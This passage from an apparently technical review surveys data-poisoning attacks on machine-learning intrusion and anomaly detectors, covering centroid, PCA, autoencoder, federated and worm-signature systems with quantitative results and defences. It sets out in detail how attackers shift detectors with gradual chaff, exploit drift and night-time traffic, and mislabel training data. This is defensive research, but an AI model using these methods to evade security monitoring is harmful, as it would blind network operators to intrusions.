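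In one experiment, a detector trained on 250 requests replaced the most similar existing record each time a new one arrived, and the attacker supplied all the new records. To hide an exploit, the attacker had to make roughly 5 to 88 replacements, equal to between 2 and 35 per cent of the initial number of records. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower movement to approximation, because many points in the space do not correspond to any real request and the attacker has to use a nearby point that does. Their method also made the requests longer and therefore more conspicuous.

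The attack needed so few requests because the exploits started close to the ball. With a detector trained on 1,000 requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge. The detector scales all requests to the same length in its space, so none can lie very far from the centre. At such short distances, the exponential growth in Nelson and Joseph's result hardly matters. If a detector starts with 1,000 records, moving the ball by 0.18 radii takes 197 chaff records when the detector keeps all its data and 180 when its memory is fixed. Keeping all the data helps mainly when the detector has already collected a lot of it. With 100,000 initial records, the attacker would need about 19,700 chaff records.

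Kloft and Laskov then calculated the share of traffic each exploit would require, which ranged from 5.5 per cent for an attack on ALT-N WebAdmin to 15.2 per cent for one on Microsoft's IIS web server. (Their text gives a looser range of 5 to 20 per cent.) They simulated both extremes against the detector that subtracts an average record. The WebAdmin attack failed with 4.5 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 6 per cent, while the IIS attack failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16 per cent. The formula therefore predicts the threshold well when its assumptions hold.

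Real attackers may need larger shares than these, since the formula assumes that chaff lands exactly at the best point. If real requests moved the model only half as far as ideal chaff, as in the first experiment, the range would rise to about 10 to 26 per cent.

Kloft and Laskov expect that an attacker would have to send an exorbitant amount of such traffic to highly visible sites. The amount would be modest on a server like the one they recorded, which received about 14,500 requests a day. To make up 5.5 per cent of that server's traffic, an attacker would need to send about 840 extra requests a day. A share of 15.2 per cent would take about 2,600, or one every 33 seconds. One compromised host among 1,000 equally active ones produces 0.1 per cent of the records and can move the centre by only about 0.001 radii. An attacker with few resources therefore has a much better chance against a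 model of one quiet server than against a model of a whole network.

Limiting the false positive rate did not protect against an attacker with enough traffic. Kloft and Laskov judged 0.5 per cent a reasonable maximum in their setting, but an attack with a 16 per cent share of the traffic still succeeded in their simulations with this limit. One reason may be that in a space with many dimensions, the attack can lie at right angles to most of the variation in innocent traffic. If the centre moves by 0.18 radii at right angles to the direction of an innocent record at the edge of the ball, its distance from that record grows by only 1.6 per cent. Innocent records further inside would stay within the ball, and the false positive rate would barely rise.

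### How well the assumptions fit a working network

An attacker who knows less about the detector than Kloft and Laskov assume has to aim short of the ball's edge, because chaff that lands outside the ball has no effect. Aiming halfway between the centre and the edge halves both the speed of the attack and the furthest displacement it can reach. The attack is still possible, but it needs more chaff to move the model a given distance.

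It is less clear how far the results apply to other detectors. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, call their learning model "admittedly quite simple". Their proofs also cover centroid detectors that first transform the data, which lets a single ball represent a complicated region of normal traffic. They do not cover autoencoders, which have no centre or fixed radius, and in which one record can change the model's response to very different traffic. The experiment also used the content of web requests, which flow records leave out and encryption would hide. The 5.5 and 15.2 per cent thresholds are specific to the detector and exploits tested.

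Experiments suggest that moving a model in small steps is a strategy that applies to more than centroids. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) tested gradual poisoning on a detector for backbone networks. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) gives approximate upper limits on the effect of any poisoning attack on a class of models that discard outliers before training. These limits assume that the training data and the later test data have nearly the same distribution, but concept drift can make them differ.

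Drift also undermines the limit ν/(1 − ν), because innocent traffic pulls the centre back to c₀ only if its own average stays there. If that average moves m radii towards the attack, the limit rises to ν/(1 − ν) + m. In the web experiment, a drift of 0.06 radii towards the nearest exploit would have hidden it without any injected traffic. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attacker's task harder, but an attacker who can watch the traffic could wait for a favourable change.

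The attacker's share of traffic may also vary. Suppose a server receives 950 innocent requests an hour by day and 150 an hour during six quiet hours at night, while an attacker sends a steady 50. The attacker's share is 5 per cent by day and 25 per cent at night, or about 6 per cent overall. If the detector has a memory of 1,000 records, the centre sits about 0.05 radii from its starting point in the evening and about 0.22 radii by morning. The morning shift is enough to hide all 20 exploits, whereas a constant share of 6 per cent would hide only the nearest one. With a memory of 20,000 records, about a day's traffic, the centre would move about 0.01 radii overnight.

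### Adaptation against security

A longer memory makes the detector harder to poison but slower to adapt to legitimate change. Suppose the average of innocent traffic moves to a new place inside the ball. A detector with a fixed memory equal to one day's traffic covers 63 per cent of the distance within a day. A detector that has kept everything for a year takes another year to cover half the distance. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise. Doubling the memory doubles the number of records needed by an attacker who supplies all the new traffic, and roughly doubles the time the detector takes to adapt.

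The detector's other protection, ignoring whatever falls outside the ball, can also block legitimate change. If an organisation installs a new service whose traffic lies outside the ball, the detector never learns from that traffic and raises alerts on it until the operator retrains the detector by hand. Chaff that stays just inside the edge still changes the model. Stopping learning when the false positive rate exceeds a maximum has a similar drawback. Legitimate drift also causes false alarms, so the detector may stop learning just when its model is out of date.

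In theory, reducing the attacker's share of the training data avoids this trade-off because it lowers the limit on displacement without lengthening the memory. A cap on each source's contribution could do this if the operator can tell sources apart and the attacker cannot easily obtain more of them. In Kloft and Laskov's experiment, limiting the attacker to 1 per cent of the training data would have kept the centre, on average, within about 0.01 radii of its starting point, which is too small a shift to hide any of the exploits.

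## Poisoning experiments on anomaly detectors

The centroid detector learns only the average position of normal traffic. Other anomaly detectors also learn how measurements vary together, which an attacker can also distort. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked such a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between distant sites. Their attacker sent fluctuating extra traffic for a week and then had a much better chance of launching a flood undetected.

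### A detector built on shared patterns

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in 2004 to find sudden changes in traffic volume, such as denial-of-service floods, in which an attacker sends a target more traffic than it can handle. Rubinstein and colleagues tested it on data from Abilene, a backbone with 12 sites. Each week of data contained 2,016 records, one for every five minutes. Each record held the average volume on each of 54 links. Thirty of these ran between sites (15 connections, counted in both directions), and the other 24 were one link into and one link out of the backbone at each site.

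These 54 volumes are correlated, because a transfer between two distant sites raises the volume on every link along its path and because most links are busier by day than at night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such shared patterns. It subtracts each link's average and finds the direction in the 54-dimensional space along which the records vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Normal backbone traffic lies close to the space spanned by the first four directions.

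The detector splits each new record y, measured from the average, into two parts:

y = ŷ + r

Here ŷ is the closest match that the four patterns can produce, and r is the residual, the part they cannot reproduce. The detector raises an alert when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold called the Q-statistic. A flood from one site to another adds a lot of traffic to the links on one path and none to the rest. The four patterns normally reproduce this badly, so most of the flood ends up in the residual.

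### Hiding a flood behind fluctuating chaff

PCA selects its patterns by variance, so the attacker needs chaff that fluctuates. Suppose the weakest of the four patterns has a variance of 64, and traffic along the path the attacker wants to flood has a variance of 25 that the patterns do not capture. The attacker sends 14 units of chaff along that path in a random half of the intervals and none in the others. This chaff averages 7 units and has a variance of 49. Because it is independent of the existing traffic, the variances add up to 74, and the path's direction replaces the weakest pattern. A steady 7 units would take just as much traffic but have no effect, because PCA subtracts the average.

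In real traffic, the patterns usually tilt towards the path without fully aligning with it. If φ is the angle between the flood's direction and the space of normal patterns, a flood of volume v leaves a residual of v · sin φ. At 90 degrees the whole flood appears in the residual, at 30 degrees half of it does, and at 10 degrees about a sixth. Poisoning of this kind therefore lets larger floods pass, but a sufficiently large flood would still trigger an alert at any of these angles.

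In the experiment, the attacker controlled one site, sent chaff along a path throughout the week when the detector collected its training data, and flooded the same path the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of sending the chaff. An attacker who knew nothing about current traffic switched the chaff on and off at random. A better-informed attacker could see the volume on the link where their traffic entered the backbone, and sent more chaff when that link was busy. The second method worked better, probably because chaff that rises and falls with real traffic reinforces an existing pattern.

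With clean training data, the detector missed 4 per cent of the floods. The better-informed attacker could double this rate by increasing the average traffic on the poisoned links by 4 per cent, and raise it to 24 per cent by increasing the traffic by 10 per cent. Rubinstein's doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports that the same 10 per cent increase raised missed attacks sevenfold rather than sixfold, which would be 28 per cent from the same starting point.

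Even then, the detector caught about three floods in four. Attackers did better by increasing the chaff slowly over several weeks, which Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog strategy. When volume grew by 5 per cent a week for three weeks, the chance of evasion reached 50 per cent. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) likewise concludes that the slow version needs much less chaff and only moderately more time. If the increases compound, volume rises by about 16 per cent in three weeks, which an operator might take for ordinary growth, but would reach more than twelve times its starting level in a year.

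These percentages measure the increase in traffic on the poisoned links, not the share of training records the attacker influences. Random chaff falls in about half of the intervals, so even a 10 per cent increase influences roughly 1,000 of the 2,016 training records. Each record describes the whole network, so an attacker at one site can affect as many records as they like. The attacker's main obstacle is volume, because adding 10 per cent to the traffic on a backbone link takes far more capacity than adding a few hundred requests a day to a quiet web server.

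### Robust estimation as a defence

Rubinstein and colleagues found that letting the detector learn more patterns did not protect it from the chaff. The extra patterns may keep the chaff from displacing a real one, but the detector still learns the pattern that the chaff created, and the flood resembles that pattern.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a defence that changes how the detector finds its patterns. It draws on robust statistics, a family of methods that limit the effect of extreme records. Variance is sensitive to such records because it squares each distance from the mean. A common robust alternative is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. Ten invented measurements show the difference:

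| Traffic on one link in ten intervals | Standard deviation | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 | 1.1 | 1 |
| The same, with 20 units of chaff in the last interval | 6.7 | 1 |
| The same, with 4 units of chaff in each of five intervals | 1.9 | 2 |

The five intervals in this example start at 98, 99, 100, 100 and 101. The single burst of 20 units multiplies the standard deviation by six and leaves the robust measure unchanged. A method that looks for the directions of greatest robust spread would therefore ignore a burst that misleads ordinary PCA. But when the attacker spreads the same 20 units over half of the intervals, the robust measure doubles, because the median protects against unusual records only when they are a minority.

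*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the same work, reports that the detector with the robust method withstands poisoning and raises significantly fewer false alarms than the original detector when the training data is poisoned. Poisoning can cause false alarms as well as missed floods because the detector has room for only four patterns. If chaff takes over one of them, the ordinary variation that pattern used to describe moves into the residual and triggers alerts.

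A developer who chooses the normal patterns by a robust method has to set the alert threshold by a robust method too. The detector derives this threshold, the Q-statistic, from the variance of the residuals in its training data. If the robust method correctly leaves the chaff out of the normal patterns, the chaff stays in the residuals, where it increases the variance and so raises the threshold. The flood would then leave a large residual but might still not trigger an alert.

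Robust estimation can also make the detector worse on clean data. It gives little weight to rare records, whether they come from an attacker or a legitimate monthly backup, so the detector may never learn that the backup is normal. Ordinary PCA would be more likely to learn it because rare records have more influence on it, which also makes it easier to poison.

### Autoencoders and falsified water levels

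PCA and autoencoders both compress and rebuild each record, and both fit the training data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Unlike PCA, which can use only flat spaces, an autoencoder can use curved ones. In both, a record rebuilt with an error of 3 adds nine times as much to the sum as one with an error of 1, so training adjusts the model most for the records that fit worst.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, concluded that autoencoders resist gradual poisoning. They studied detectors that learn from an industrial plant's gauge readings, such as water levels, and from the states of its pumps and valves. Their attacker knows everything about the model and its training, and falsifies the readings of one gauge, for example to show a nearly empty tank so that the plant's controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The developer retrains the detector periodically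 but leaves out any data that triggered an alert, so the attacker has to falsify the readings a little at a time.

Finding the best poison is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

choose P to minimise L(A, w(P)), where w(P) = argmin over w of L(D ∪ P, w)

Here A is the attack the intruder wants to hide, D the clean training data, P the poison, w the model's weights and L the error in reconstructing the data. The inner problem is ordinary training on D and P together. The outer problem is to find a P that gives the trained model a small error on A. Neither P nor normal data may trigger an alert during the poisoning.

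Kravchik and Shabtai tested two poisoning methods. The first moves the false readings step by step from the normal signal towards the attack, much as chaff moves a centroid. The second works backwards through the training process to calculate how a small change in the poisoned data would alter the finished model. In their tests, the second method took 26 to 54 times as long per step as the first.

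They applied both to recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They could not hide any of the ten attacks they selected at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, four succeeded at between a third and 70 per cent of their original strength. One of the four needed no poison, because the alert threshold was too loose to catch the weakened attack. Halving the threshold stopped it, and adding two related measurements to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai attributed the resistance to the physics of the plant, which ties the measurements together, and possibly to the small number of parameters in their model.

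Two years later, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with the same first author, reached a very different result. It tested seven of the ten SWaT attacks on models that read 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time. The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences. The slower method succeeded in 20. Each method also succeeded in seven of eight tests on two data sets from water distribution networks, one real and one simulated.

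The 2022 results reverse some of those from 2020. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide SWaT's attack number 31 at the stricter threshold, but in 2022 the step-by-step method hid it at every sequence length. A model with four particular measurements from the first tank withstood attacks 33 and 36 in 2020, but both attacks succeeded in the 2022 study, which used the same four measurements.

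Several differences between the studies could account for this. Kravchik and colleagues rebuilt the attacks by altering normal recordings, because they did not know the true readings during the original attacks. They left out three of the ten earlier attacks, including the two that had taken a flow meter furthest outside its normal range. They retrained from the existing model, and when poison caused false alarms on normal data, they added clean data until the alarms stopped. The comparison does not show which of these differences weakened the detector. But because both studies used the same plant, it undermines the claim that physical structure alone makes an autoencoder hard to poison.

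In the 2022 study's tests on artificial signals, poisoning could eventually make the model accept almost any attack, but often only after the attacker had supplied several times as much data as the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues consider such long campaigns impractical, because normal drift would undo the effect and a human operator might notice. Making the detection threshold stricter by halving it caused many attacks on SWaT to fail, and on that data the developer could have cut it to a quarter of its default without causing any false alarms.

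The poisoning was even harder in a simulated chemical plant, where the process reacts to false readings. A controller that receives a false flow reading closes a valve, which changes the pressure and levels elsewhere and may expose the attack. Recorded data cannot react this way, so the tests on recordings may make poisoning look easier than it would be in a working plant.

### Malicious traffic already in the training data

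Neither autoencoder study used network traffic. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) did in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*. They mixed recorded attacks into the normal training data of six neural anomaly detectors, at rates of 5, 8 and 12 per cent. This interference was simpler than in the autoencoder studies. Nobody designed the records to mislead a model, so the experiment measures contamination. The results are averages of 20 runs.

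The most relevant of the three data sets is CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which simulates a fairly modern network and contains about 16 million records. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that raise an alert with the share of alerts that are genuine. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | How it recognises unusual traffic | Clean | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
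| DUAD | Rebuilding error, after repeatedly reselecting its training data | 67.5 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| Deep autoencoder | Rebuilding error | 63.0 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| NeuTraLAD | Comparison of a record with altered copies of itself | 61.7 | 49.1 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| ALAD | Rebuilding error in networks trained against each other | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| DAGMM | Low probability under a mixture of bell-shaped distributions | 41.7 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 15.9 |
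| DSEBM | A learned score that rises for unusual records | 32.9 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

Five of the six detectors lost between 10 and 13 points at the lowest rate in the table. The sixth, DSEBM, barely changed, but it performed so badly on clean data that its stability is of little use to an operator. For the deep autoencoder, the share of attacks that raised no alert rose from 42 per cent on clean data to 58 per cent at the highest rate.

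DUAD has a built-in defence that groups similar records during training and keeps the groups with little internal variation, on the assumption that attacks vary more than normal traffic. On NSL-KDD, an older data set, this worked almost perfectly, and the score stayed between 91 and 92 at every poisoning rate. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, some attacks look so much like normal traffic that the grouping could not separate them, and DUAD's score fell by more than a third. It still scored higher than the other five detectors at every rate.

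About 80 per cent of the records in the third data set, KDDCUP, are attacks, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make the majority class "normal". The detectors therefore learned mostly from attacks, and the "contamination" consisted of ordinary traffic. The autoencoder's fall from 93.8 to 69.9 on this data shows how the algorithm responds to contamination, but it is weak evidence of what intruders could achieve by poisoning the training data.

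Even the lowest contamination rate in the table would require about 50 compromised hosts on a network of 1,000 equally active ones. In a test closer to a realistic attack, Nkashama and colleagues added a single kind of malicious traffic to the autoencoder's training data, at a rate of 1 per cent. When they used traffic from a botnet, a group of compromised machines under common control, the trained model detected none of the botnet traffic in the test data. The overall F1 score fell from 63 to 53.

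The paper describes this as an example of a backdoor attack, but it does not need a trigger because the model learned to treat botnet traffic as normal. This result is more worrying than those in the table because the malicious records reinforce one another. One repetitive kind of traffic at 1 per cent gives the model a consistent pattern to learn, while mixed attacks at 5 per cent pull it in many directions. In one test, the mixed attacks even improved the detection of infiltration and SQL injection, an attack on databases, but they also caused more false alarms.

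Nkashama and colleagues also gave the developer an unusual advantage by setting the alert threshold on a labelled fifth of the test data, choosing the value with the best F1 score. An operator with no labelled attacks would have to guess the threshold or derive it from the contaminated traffic, and could do worse at every contamination rate.

### Detectors trained across many devices

Some developers use federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its own data and sends the result to a coordinator, which merges the contributions into one global model. This keeps the traffic private but prevents the coordinator from inspecting it. An attacker who completely controls a device can either train its model on false traffic or send a false model directly.

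An attacker who can falsify a device's model has much more power than one who can only send traffic. Suppose the coordinator averages the models of 100 devices. If the attacker can only send traffic, the software on a compromised device still follows the normal training procedure, and its model can shift the average by only a hundredth of its own change. If the attacker can falsify the model, they can make the change a hundred times larger and move the average as far as they want, unless the coordinator rejects extreme contributions.

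F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes two kinds of attack on a detector that records which programs start which others and treats rare pairs as suspicious. In the first, a malicious device could report impossible negative values for a pair. F-Secure says the coordinator can easily stop this by discarding any model that contains a negative value. In the second, which is harder to recognise, the device launches many rare pairs of programs unrelated to the planned intrusion, which lowers the thresholds that separate suspicious scores from ordinary ones.

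In a hypothetical example, a detector flags the rarest 1 per cent of 10,000 pairs, which is 100 pairs, including the one the attacker intends to use. The attacker then adds 200 pairs that are rarer still. The detector now flags the rarest 102 of the 10,200 pairs, all of which the attacker added, so the pair needed for the intrusion passes. The attack works because the threshold depends on how many rarer pairs the detector has seen, and it does not make the intrusion look any more normal. A network detector that takes its threshold from a percentile of recent scores has the same weakness, and an attacker could exploit it with unusual but harmless flows.

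### Why the experiments disagree

The rule for choosing training data explains much of the difference. The contaminated detectors of Nkashama and colleagues trained on every record, while the industrial autoencoders trained only on data that had raised no alert. Training minimises the sum of squared errors, so excluding data that raises an alert limits the influence of any one poisoned record. Halving the largest error allowed reduces the most that an accepted record can add to the sum to a quarter. This fits the finding that stricter thresholds made the industrial detectors much harder to poison. But the rule gives no protection during first training, because no earlier model exists to raise alerts.

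The type of data determines how many measurements the attacker controls. In the water plant, a false level reading conflicts with accurate readings from the flow meter and the pump, which is presumably why additional measurements helped in the 2020 experiments. Someone who opens a network connection sets its bytes, packets and duration together and can keep them consistent, so adding more statistics about the same connection would probably help less than adding another gauge does in the plant. A measurement from elsewhere, such as a server's own record of what it did, would be closer to an additional gauge.

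However, the industrial attacker can replace a gauge's true readings, while an attacker with append access can only add data. The results from water plants alone therefore do not show whether network detectors are easier or harder to poison.

How much the attacker needs to know depends on the attack. Kravchik and colleagues used artificial signals to test whether poison designed for one model worked on others. The poison worked on its intended model in 16 of 30 settings. In 13 of those 16, it also worked when the developer trained the model with a second optimisation method, and in 9 it worked with a third. (The paper's text gives these rates as 40 and 28 per cent, but its results table shows that those figures count every setting twice. The correct rates are 81 and 56 per cent.) Poison designed for models that read short sequences usually worked on models that read longer ones, but seldom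 the other way round.

The same approach failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, a different type of model that looks for local patterns in a sequence. The poison reduced this model's error on the attack by about as much as it had reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to avoid an alert. Keeping the type of model secret may therefore give a developer some protection against carefully designed poison. Secrecy would not help against the botnet traffic in Nkashama and colleagues' experiment, because nobody had adapted that traffic to any model.

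## Poisoning detectors trained on labelled traffic

An attacker's record needs a label before it can affect a traffic classifier. The developer's labelling process assigns that label, so an attacker with append access cannot choose it. What the attacker can achieve depends largely on how that process handles their traffic.

### Where the labels come from

The developer can ask analysts to label traffic by hand. A sender cannot control the label an analyst assigns but can make the traffic hard to judge. Flow records do not include the content of the traffic, so an analyst looking at a long encrypted upload to a storage service may need evidence from the machine that sent it to tell whether it is a backup or stolen data.

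Labelling takes less work if the developer runs a signature-based detector over the recorded traffic and marks whatever raises an alert as malicious. But a sender can then get an attack labelled benign by making sure it matches no signature, or get a harmless packet labelled malicious by including bytes that match one.

A developer who knows which machines are infected can instead label traffic by host and mark everything those machines send as malicious. This works well in a laboratory, but on a working network an infected laptop still fetches mail and software updates, and the rule marks those connections as malicious too. If nobody has discovered that a machine is compromised, all of its traffic is labelled benign, including any malicious connections.

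Honeypot traffic can get wrong labels under either of two rules. If the developer marks everything that reaches the honeypot as malicious, an attacker can send it ordinary requests, which would then be labelled malicious. The Kyoto2016 data set, which comes from honeypots at Kyoto University, instead relies on an intrusion detector, antivirus software and a program that recognises exploit code to determine which sessions count as attacks, according to *既存通信データセットに対する中毒攻撃を想定した敵対的学習データ生成の試行* (桑山, 嶋田 and colleagues, 2021). An attack that all three tools miss would enter the data as normal traffic.

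### A model that labels its own training data

When a developer lets the current model label new traffic, any intrusion the model misses enters the training data labelled as benign, which makes the next model more likely to miss similar ones. This can happen without any intent to poison the data, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately by sending traffic that the model only just classifies as benign.

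A simple invented example shows how the errors build up. A classifier gives each flow a suspicion score. Benign flows average 0, malicious flows are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the boundary is set at 5, halfway between the benign average and the malicious average of 10. The attacker sends harmless flows that score just under 5 until they make up a tenth of the benign training data. This raises the benign average to 0.5 and the boundary to 5.25, so the attacker can send the next batch with slightly higher scores.

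If analysts label the malicious flows correctly, the boundary approaches 10/(2 − q), where q is the attacker's share of the benign data. With a share of a tenth, it stops at about 5.26. If the model assigns the labels, it also stops counting flows between 5 and 5.25 as malicious. The flows it still recognises as malicious have a higher average, which pushes the boundary up again, towards 15/(3 − 2q), or about 5.36. The difference grows with the attacker's share:

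| Attacker's share of the benign training data | Attacks missed with correct labels | Attacks missed when the model assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

These figures leave out the missed attacks that join the benign data, which would move the boundary a little further. In the middle column, the attack works even though the labels are correct, because the attacker's flows really are harmless. Self-labelling strengthens the attack by also removing the malicious examples that would hold the boundary in place. A developer can weaken the attack by training only on flows that the model classifies with confidence, since the attacker then has to stay further from the boundary. But the model would learn less from the unfamiliar traffic that made retraining necessary.

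### Misleading flows sent to worm detectors

The worm-signature generators of the mid-2000s relied on automatic labels. Polygraph, for example, received a pool of suspicious flows and a pool of innocuous flows from a separate classifier, and looked for byte strings that the suspicious flows shared. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed how a worm could contaminate the suspicious pool just by sending traffic. Alongside each copy of itself, the worm sends a fake flow that resembles the real one but lacks the bytes needed to exploit the target.

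An attacker can write the worm without knowing how the classifier chooses suspicious flows. A honeypot records both the real worm flow and the fake one because it records everything it receives. A scan detector marks both because they come from an address that has already probed many unused ones. A detector based on byte frequencies treats both alike because their frequencies are the same. Some systems record only what an infected honeypot sends out. This excludes the first fake flow, but the worm on that honeypot soon sends more fake flows, which these systems do record.

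Polygraph is designed to tolerate some innocuous traffic in the suspicious pool, so it sorts the flows into groups. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared strings are rarest in innocuous traffic. If each byte has an independent chance p of matching innocuous traffic, shared strings with a total length of m bytes match with probability pᵐ, so longer shared strings look rarer. Two copies of the worm share only the few bytes that the exploit requires, but each copy shares longer random strings with its own fake flow. Polygraph therefore groups each copy with its fake flow and derives a signature from random strings that no other copy contains.

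With one fake flow per copy, half of the suspicious pool is noise. Polygraph's designers had reported that it tolerated at least 80 per cent noise, but that noise was not designed to mislead it. Tolerance of random errors is therefore a poor guide to how a system will cope with an attacker.

The developer can prevent this mislabelling by monitoring the receiving machine and marking a flow as suspicious only if it takes control of a program. In *Paragraph*, also from 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song consider such monitoring reliable, although it slows a server significantly. They then show that a worm can mislead Polygraph by including irrelevant strings in its real copies, even when every label is correct.

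In one version, the worm has α irrelevant strings and includes each with probability p. After the system has collected s copies, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared in every copy, and the signature treats them as essential. A new copy escapes if it lacks any of them, so the expected share of missed copies is

F = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, the signature misses about 70 per cent of new copies after 100 samples and 15 per cent after 500. More data eventually defeats this attack, but the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues found that, even under conditions favourable to Polygraph, such attacks could let a worm infect 33 per cent of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 per cent.

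Both attacks need only append access. The numbers do not apply to today's traffic classifiers, which weigh many measurements together instead of requiring every one to match. The weakness in the labelling remains, because a developer who labels flows by their source, or by whether they reached a honeypot, still lets the sender influence the label.

### Moving the boundary over many updates

A traffic classifier's decision boundary separates the records it classifies as benign from those it classifies as malicious. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that pushes this boundary a little further towards the malicious side at each update. The attacker takes benign records at the outer edge of the normal data, moves them outwards until the model classifies them as malicious, then moves them back to the benign side. The resulting records resemble attacks but carry a benign label.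 When the developer retrains the model on them, the boundary moves outwards, and the attacker repeats the process from there.

Many data sets have few records at the outer edge, so the attack also draws random subsets of the benign data and uses the edge of each subset. This provides many more starting points.

Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds of this attack on three data sets and repeated each experiment ten times. The targets were naive Bayes, which combines evidence from the measurements as if they were independent; logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements; and four versions of the support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on records from the same source as the training data, before and after the attack.

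| Model | KDDCUP99 | NSL-KDD | Kyoto 2006+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 92.6 → 36.8 | 89.0 → 61.6 | 95.4 → 57.0 |
| Logistic regression | 97.9 → 81.2 | 85.4 → 73.2 | 98.3 → 54.2 |
| SVM, linear | 98.1 → 72.8 | 95.8 → 68.8 | 98.9 → 53.8 |
| SVM, radial | 98.1 → 74.6 | 95.8 → 60.6 | 98.2 → 53.6 |
| SVM, sigmoid | 96.4 → 70.1 | 95.1 → 52.1 | 97.3 → 47.9 |
| SVM, polynomial | 92.9 → 39.9 | 89.2 → 39.0 | 93.2 → 41.3 |

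Every model lost at least 12 percentage points. In the first two data sets, only 2,000 of the 6,820 records used for this measurement are benign, so a model that labelled every record benign would score 29 per cent. The polynomial SVM ended about ten points above that. The losses built up over time. After five rounds on KDDCUP99, naive Bayes had lost 32 points, but the other five models had lost only between 5 and 8.

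The attack may require a great deal of poison. Li and colleagues set the poisoning ratio at 7 per cent but do not state whether this limits each round or the whole attack. They also define it once relative to all training records and once relative to the benign ones. If the limit applies to each round, as the procedure suggests, the attacker's share of the KDDCUP99 training data could reach about 11 per cent after five rounds and 35 per cent after 15 if the ratio is relative to benign records, or 29 and 64 per cent if it is relative to all records. One compromised host on a large network could supply only a much smaller share.

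The position of the records also matters. Li and colleagues tested their method against another SVM-based intrusion detector and compared it with adding ordinary benign records and with adding random records that the detector accepted. Their method reduced the detection rate more than either alternative on all three data sets.

The attacker in this study cannot alter existing records or their labels, so the result is relevant to an operator whose data store is secure, but only under further conditions. The attacker must know the training data and be able to find out how the model classifies trial records, which a detector that alerts only an analyst would not reveal. The developer must also label the new records as the current model does, or at least accept them as benign. Li and colleagues added rows of numbers directly to the training set, whereas an attacker on a network would have to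 produce connections with those measurements.

### Experiments with false labels

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels of training records without changing the measurements. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023) tested random flipping at a rate of 20 per cent in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*. The attacker needs write access to the stored records or control of the labelling process. An attacker who can only send traffic can cause some wrong labels, but cannot change the label of an arbitrary record already in the store.

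Other experiments add new records with false labels. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) took recorded traffic from seven families of botnet malware, made the malicious flows slightly longer and larger, and added some of them to the training data as benign. The detection rate for such flows fell by about 60 percentage points across three kinds of classifier, according to 桑山 and colleagues. The attacker in this experiment has full access to the server that holds the training data.

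The countermeasure that Apruzzese and colleagues propose depends on that assumption. The developer stores every record in a disguised form, for example with all durations multiplied by a secret number, and reverses the change just before training. If an intruder who doesn't know about the disguise writes records directly into the store, the reversal distorts them. This greatly reduced the damage in the experiment. The countermeasure would not help against append access, because the developer's own system would disguise and restore the attacker's traffic like any other traffic.

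桑山 and colleagues, at Nagoya University, measured how the damage grows with the poisoning rate. They trained a linear SVM on 100 clean records from Kyoto2016, half of them attacks. They made the poison by relabelling the attack records as benign, then adjusting each record's measurements step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. They added up to 50 of these records, tested the resulting classifier on 4,000 sessions from the following month, and averaged the results over ten runs.

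| Poisoning rate | Accuracy | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9% | 72.1% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 70.2% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 66.2% | 10.3% |
| 26% | 76.6% | 63.0% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 52.8% | 8.2% |
| 32% | 59.1% | 22.0% | 3.8% |
| 33.3% | 53.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |

(The paper prints some of the last values with a misplaced decimal point. The corrected values here agree with its accuracy figures.)

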